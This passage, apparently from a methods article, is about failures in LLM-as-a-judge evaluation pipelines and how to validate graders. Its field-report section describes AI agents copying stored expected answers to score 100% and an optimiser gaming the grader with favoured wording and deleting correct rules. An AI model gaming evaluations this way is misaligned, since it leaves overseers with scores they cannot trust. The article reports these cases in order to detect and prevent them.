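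Wu and colleagues also ran a small blind test in which ten volunteers, all graduate students, compared the two optimisers' answers to 20 questions. On average, 87% preferred the answer that Llama had marked higher. Llama's marks differed on all 20 questions, so the test shows that people could usually see the differences reflected in its marks. It doesn't show how large the average improvement was, and the volunteers were not experts in the subjects of the questions.

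## Failures in working pipelines and the safeguards against them

Besides the grader, a score in a working pipeline depends on the code that reads the grader's replies, the correct loading of the expert labels and, often, an optimiser that rewrites prompts to raise the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures in all three during several months of running such pipelines. An error that would normally spoil one score does more damage when an optimiser is attached, because the optimiser keeps any prompt change that raises the faulty score.

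Wahi ran ten evaluation suites. Nine cover contracts and compliance, with 9 to 100 cases each, and the tenth covers code quality in 54 repositories. The report refers to eleven kinds of failure but lists twelve.

| Where the error arose | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grader | Overrated tidy code with serious defects; treated a typo as worse than an illegal contract term; failed correct explanations for their wording; chose a score before giving reasons |
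| Scoring code | Gave unreadable replies a middling mark; crashed on correct answers in a new format; failed correct quotations for being too short |
| Labels | Reversed some reviewers' decisions; demanded an answer that no sensible analysis would give |
| Response to the scoring | Agents copied stored answers; an optimiser adopted the grader's favourite wording; tuning fitted a grader to a few labels |

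Some of the grader's errors were errors of judgement rather than attention. One software library had production passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The grader noticed the error handling, called it defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5. In a test suite on contracts, the grader failed an answer that had flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, because the answer had not also flagged a stray semicolon.

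### How a broken prompt won

In an early version of the code-quality pipeline, an optimiser rewrote the grader's prompt to bring its marks closer to the reference marks. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader then replied in ordinary prose, and the scoring code couldn't find any marks in it, so it entered its default of 3 out of 5 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the pipeline chose the broken prompt.

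Giving every answer a 3 looked more accurate than it was because most reference marks were near the middle, and the original grader had given too many 4s and 5s. Calculating kappa would have revealed the problem, since it is zero when a grader gives every answer the same mark.

The pipeline in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead defaults to a safety score of 0 when it can't read the grader's verdict. This avoids inflating the system's score but penalises the system for a fault in the grader. Wahi's code also had the opposite problem to the default of 3. When a new prompt led the answering system to return its findings as a list, the scoring script crashed, and correct answers could end up with a pass rate of zero.

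Scoring code can also misread a clear verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether models abandon correct answers when users object. Their code looked for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". The longer word contains the shorter one, so the code read every "incorrect" as "correct". The first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, so they knew that a count of zero was impossible.

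Empty replies are harder to notice. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that graders sometimes returned correctly formatted but empty output. How often this happened varied with the model, language and prompt, so a comparison between languages could partly reflect how often the grader failed to answer.

### How a wrong label removed correct rules

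In the compliance suites, a program converted human reviewers' decisions into labels. If a particular piece of text was missing from a record, the program labelled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The answering system correctly flagged this, but the grader followed the wrong label and marked the answer as a false alarm. To correct the supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt, which raised the system's score but made it worse at its job.

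Someone comparing a few dozen labels with the reviewers' comments might have noticed the error.

Another bad label exposed agents that were copying answers. It required the system to report a full stop in a contract's standard opening as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Some agents passed this case anyway because they had access to files and copied the expected answers from stored results of earlier runs. They scored 100% on the suite's 47 cases, but the same system scored 68.1% without file access or stored results. On six suites, runs with access always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

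Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that copied answers selectively could still avoid detection.

### How wording raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%

The compliance suites separately scored the system's decision about a clause, the passage it flagged and its explanation. A language model judged whether the explanation matched the reviewer's. The optimiser instructed the system to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that had earned higher marks. As mentioned earlier, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any gain in precision.

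Separate scores make this kind of problem easier to see, because a single combined score would have risen. The mechanism is clear, but the size of the jump is uncertain because Wahi doesn't give the number of explanations behind the two percentages. No single suite has a size that could produce both percentages, so the two runs either graded different numbers of explanations or combined several suites.

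### A grader that agreed on 15 repositories but not on 54

Wahi also tuned the code-quality grader mentioned earlier. Its exact agreement with the reference marks was 80% on 15 repositories but 51.9% on the full set of 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is probably part of the explanation.

The source of the labels also changed, however. Senior engineers had marked 15 of the repositories, and a language model had marked the other 39 after being tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. If the tuning set was those same 15, the grader matched 12 of the engineers' 15 marks and 16 of the model's 39 (41%). Some of the 23 mismatches with the model may be errors in the model's labels. Having engineers mark some of the 39 would have helped to separate the grader's errors from the model's.

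The same data limit what Wahi can say about improving the grader. Four rounds of changes to the prompt's content did not increase exact agreement. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised it from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the most effective change, but it means exact agreement on five more repositories than in the previous round and three more than at the start. The average error also fell, from 0.67 at the start to 0.57, so the change is worth trying, although the evidence for it is thin.

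### What one author's field report can establish

One well-described case in a field report is enough to show that a failure happens and how. Readers can check much of the reasoning themselves. For example, a default of 3 will lower the average error under the conditions described, whoever runs the pipeline.

Wahi's report can't show how common these failures are, because Wahi recorded them while doing other work. All the systems used the same family of models, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Nobody outside the company can inspect the data.

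The evidence for the safeguards is weaker still, because there was no pipeline without them for comparison. Wahi's current system separates the components that propose changes from the one that applies them, and mechanical checks can overrule a language model's approval. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and a language model's review before lowering the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so rerunning the tests was essential to catch them. But the 13 include the placeholder prompt, which, according to the rest of the report, won until a person noticed it.

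Wahi defends only one claim that a gain carried over to new cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

### A validation procedure

The following steps would catch many of these failures. Their order matters because, for example, testing a grader against bad references wastes the experts' time.

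#### 1. Check the references with a second expert

A second expert, rather than a language model, should review the references before anyone measures the grader. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested ways of finding bad items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. A panel of language models found 11% of the pairs that a separate group of people considered bad, while a single person found 47%.

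The panel still had the higher overall accuracy, 94.9% compared with 86.9%, because only 5.5% of the pairs were bad. Only 16% of the pairs the single person flagged were actually bad. A second expert's objection should therefore lead to a discussion or a third opinion, not an automatic change to the reference.

#### 2. Take expert labels from the intended use

Experts should label answers from the same system, and to the same kinds of question, that the score will describe. Arawjo recommends choosing these answers at random and labeling at least 30 per system, with 15 as the absolute minimum. When several systems answer the same questions, experts should label answers to the same questions for every system. They should label without seeing the grader's verdicts.

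The kinds of answer that are harder for the grader should get more human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study is more efficient when it collects more human ratings where the grader's marks predict them poorly.

#### 3. Separate tuning, selection and held-out questions by topic

Tuning the prompt, choosing the winning prompt and running the final test should each use a separate set of questions, with no topics shared between sets, as in the GEPA study of a research agent. All rewordings of a question belong in the same set.

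Wahi's optimiser receives only the overall pass rate on held-out cases, not the individual failures. This prevents copying, but repeatedly choosing prompts by that pass rate would still turn the held-out cases into selection cases. A more basic problem is that seven of the ten suites were too small to have any held-out cases under Wahi's rules, and most of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points.

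#### 4. Reject unreadable verdicts

A pipeline should record an unreadable verdict as missing, retry the grading, and stop the run if too many verdicts are unreadable. In an early test for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), code could read only about 76% of one grader's verdicts. After the researchers enforced a fixed output format, at least 99.8% of every grader's verdicts were valid. They abandoned any rerun in which more than 1% of the verdicts were unreadable.

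Saving the grader's raw replies makes later checks possible. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) re-examined all 486,620 replies from its grader and found that more than 99.9% had the required format. Counting how often each verdict occurs would have exposed both Wahi's column of 3s and the missing "incorrect" verdicts.

If some verdicts are still unreadable, the report should give a range, counting them first as all failures and then as all passes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar range for a grader that returned unreadable output in 153 of 735 comparisons. Its lower figure excludes those cases rather than counting them all in the favourable direction, so the true rate could fall below the range.

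#### 5. Fix the model and prompt versions

The record of a score should identify the exact model, prompt, settings, scoring code, references and labels. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in the score came from the answers or the grading. But fixing the versions doesn't make a grader perfectly repeatable. The graders in *Pinned and Still Unstable* still changed some verdicts between runs.

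Storing the answers separately from their grades also helps. Aamir and Bin Adil could correct their scoring code and regrade the saved answers in minutes, without spending hours generating new ones.

#### 6. Regrade with another model family and with people after optimisation

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, used a second grader to check its main one, DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 3,000 responses without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and another 252 responses on which the graders agreed, without seeing either grader's verdict.

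Scores were 4 to 15 points higher with Claude as the grader, but the study's significant differences stayed significant and in the same direction.

The human labels also reveal mistakes that both graders made. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of all responses, and on about three fifths of those where it disagreed with Claude. These figures imply that Claude gave the same verdict on around 60% of the responses DeepSeek got wrong, so regrading with Claude alone would have missed those errors. Human regrading matters even more after optimisation, which can exploit such shared errors. The human graders should see old and new answers in random order, without knowing which prompt produced them.

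#### 7. Check again after any change

A small, permanent set of labelled answers can catch sudden faults after an update to the model, prompt or scoring code. For the question about the unconscious patient, the set should include the correct paraphrase, the correct alternative treatment and the dangerous answer that recommends fruit juice.

When the answering system changes, experts also need to label some of its new answers. Zhou found a rise in wrongly accepted answers after training, which a fixed set of old answers would not have shown.

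Changes to the safeguards need checking too. The instructions for Wahi's optimiser allowed four edits per round, but the checking code normally rejected more than two.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and 90% are correct. Only about 20 are wrong, and the estimate of specificity depends entirely on those 20. If the grader rejects 16 of them, its specificity is 0.80, with a 95% margin of roughly

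1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.175

or about 18 points. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98, so the grader might miss more than a third of wrong answers or hardly any. To reduce the margin to 5 points, experts would need about 246 wrong answers, which means labelling roughly 2,500 answers chosen at random.

Including more wrong answers in the sample takes much less labelling. The next table assumes 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The last column shows the margin of error in the Rogan–Gladen corrected accuracy that comes from the labels alone.

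| Labelled answers | Specificity | Sensitivity | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 correct, 20 wrong | ±18 points | ±3 points | ±4.5 points |
| 156 correct, 44 wrong | ±12 points | ±3 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 correct, 100 wrong | ±8 points | ±4 points | ±5.2 points |

An equal split of correct and wrong answers cuts the margin of error for specificity by more than half and widens the one for sensitivity by only about one point. It makes the corrected accuracy slightly less precise, because 90% of the system's answers are correct and grading errors on those affect the overall score more. The best split therefore depends on the purpose. A sample meant to test whether a grader catches dangerous answers, or whether it is safe to optimise against, should include many wrong answers.

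For the corrected accuracy, Lee and colleagues give a rule that applies when sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1:

*m*₀ ≈ *m*₁ (1/*p* − 1) √[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

The symbols have the same meanings as in the correction formula, with *m*₀ for wrong answers and *m*₁ for correct ones. *p* is 0.875, which gives the 44 wrong and 156 correct answers in the table. The paper suggests first labelling about ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates.

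#### Finding wrong answers to label

Nobody knows which answers are wrong until an expert checks them. If experts check only the answers that the grader rejected, they will find many wrong ones but miss every wrong answer that the grader accepted. With the error rates above, 100 of 1,000 answers would be wrong, and the grader would reject 80 of those and accept 20. Those 20 would be among 875 accepted answers, and their share of the 100 wrong answers is the amount by which specificity falls short of 1.

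Experts need some other way to find them. They can look at answers on which a second grader disagrees, choose questions that the system often gets wrong, or write plausible wrong answers themselves. Invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so their results should be reported separately.

Estimating overall agreement also requires weights when the sample over-represents wrong answers or disagreements. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, disagreements between the graders made up half of the human-labelled sample but only 8.4% of the regraded responses. Without weights, DeepSeek's agreement with the human would have appeared to be about 77% instead of 91.4%.

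### Sending uncertain grades to people

Experts can also correct individual grades while the pipeline is running. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested SURE, a method that sends only uncertain grades to a person. They used 46 students' answers to 130 programming and open questions. Each AI grader marked every answer 20 times, using a rubric but no model answer. The most common mark became the grade, and its share of the 20 runs measured certainty. If that share was below 70%, a human mark replaced the grade.

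The researchers chose the 70% threshold on one assignment and tested it on four others. They also combined the three models' marks, so that disagreement between the models lowered certainty. They treated the mark that most of the human graders had given as the correct one.

| Grader | Correct marks with SURE | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 78% | 42% to 59% |
| gpt-5-nano | 87% | 40% to 80% |
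| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78% to 87% |
| All three models combined | 93% | 26% to 58% |
| Human graders alone | 91% to 95% | None |

The combined models with human review (SURE) were about as accurate as a typical human grader. Review also prevented the largest errors. Under fully automatic grading, the combined models scored one student's assignment 3.2 points below the range of human grades on a ten-point scale. With SURE, the largest gap was 0.4 points.

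These results probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. To simulate regrading, the researchers gave each flagged answer an existing mark from one of the three or four people whose marks had determined the correct mark, so the replacement was more likely to match it. The time savings also exclude the time needed to run the models.

#### Consistent errors pass unnoticed

SURE can't flag an error that a grader makes every time. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong marks often had the support of all or nearly all 20 runs. An earlier version of one rubric required the grader to deduct a point unless the student explicitly mentioned "division by zero", and GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0". With a better rubric, wrong marks for that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the grading models also changed.

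Combining different models can expose some of these errors. In a further test, GPT-5 was so consistent that SURE saved about 93% of human grading time, and 87% of course grades fell within the human range. Adding two weaker models raised that share to 96% but reduced the time saved to about 40%. Without human review, only 24% of the combination's course grades fell within the human range, compared with 78% for GPT-5 alone. The weaker models made the combined grades less accurate, but their disagreements helped identify answers for people to regrade. Some of the improvement must also have come from people regrading about eight times as much, and the study didn't test how much the same amount of regrading would have helped if the answers had been chosen at random.

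When models share a mistake, as in the glucagon example, their grades will still agree, so nobody would review them. The problem is likely to be worse after optimisation, because an optimiser gains most from errors that a grader makes consistently.

People should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged grades. If they find no errors in 100, the true error rate among unflagged grades could still be about 3%. In a clinical pipeline with 10,000 unflagged answers, that would be up to 300 wrong grades.
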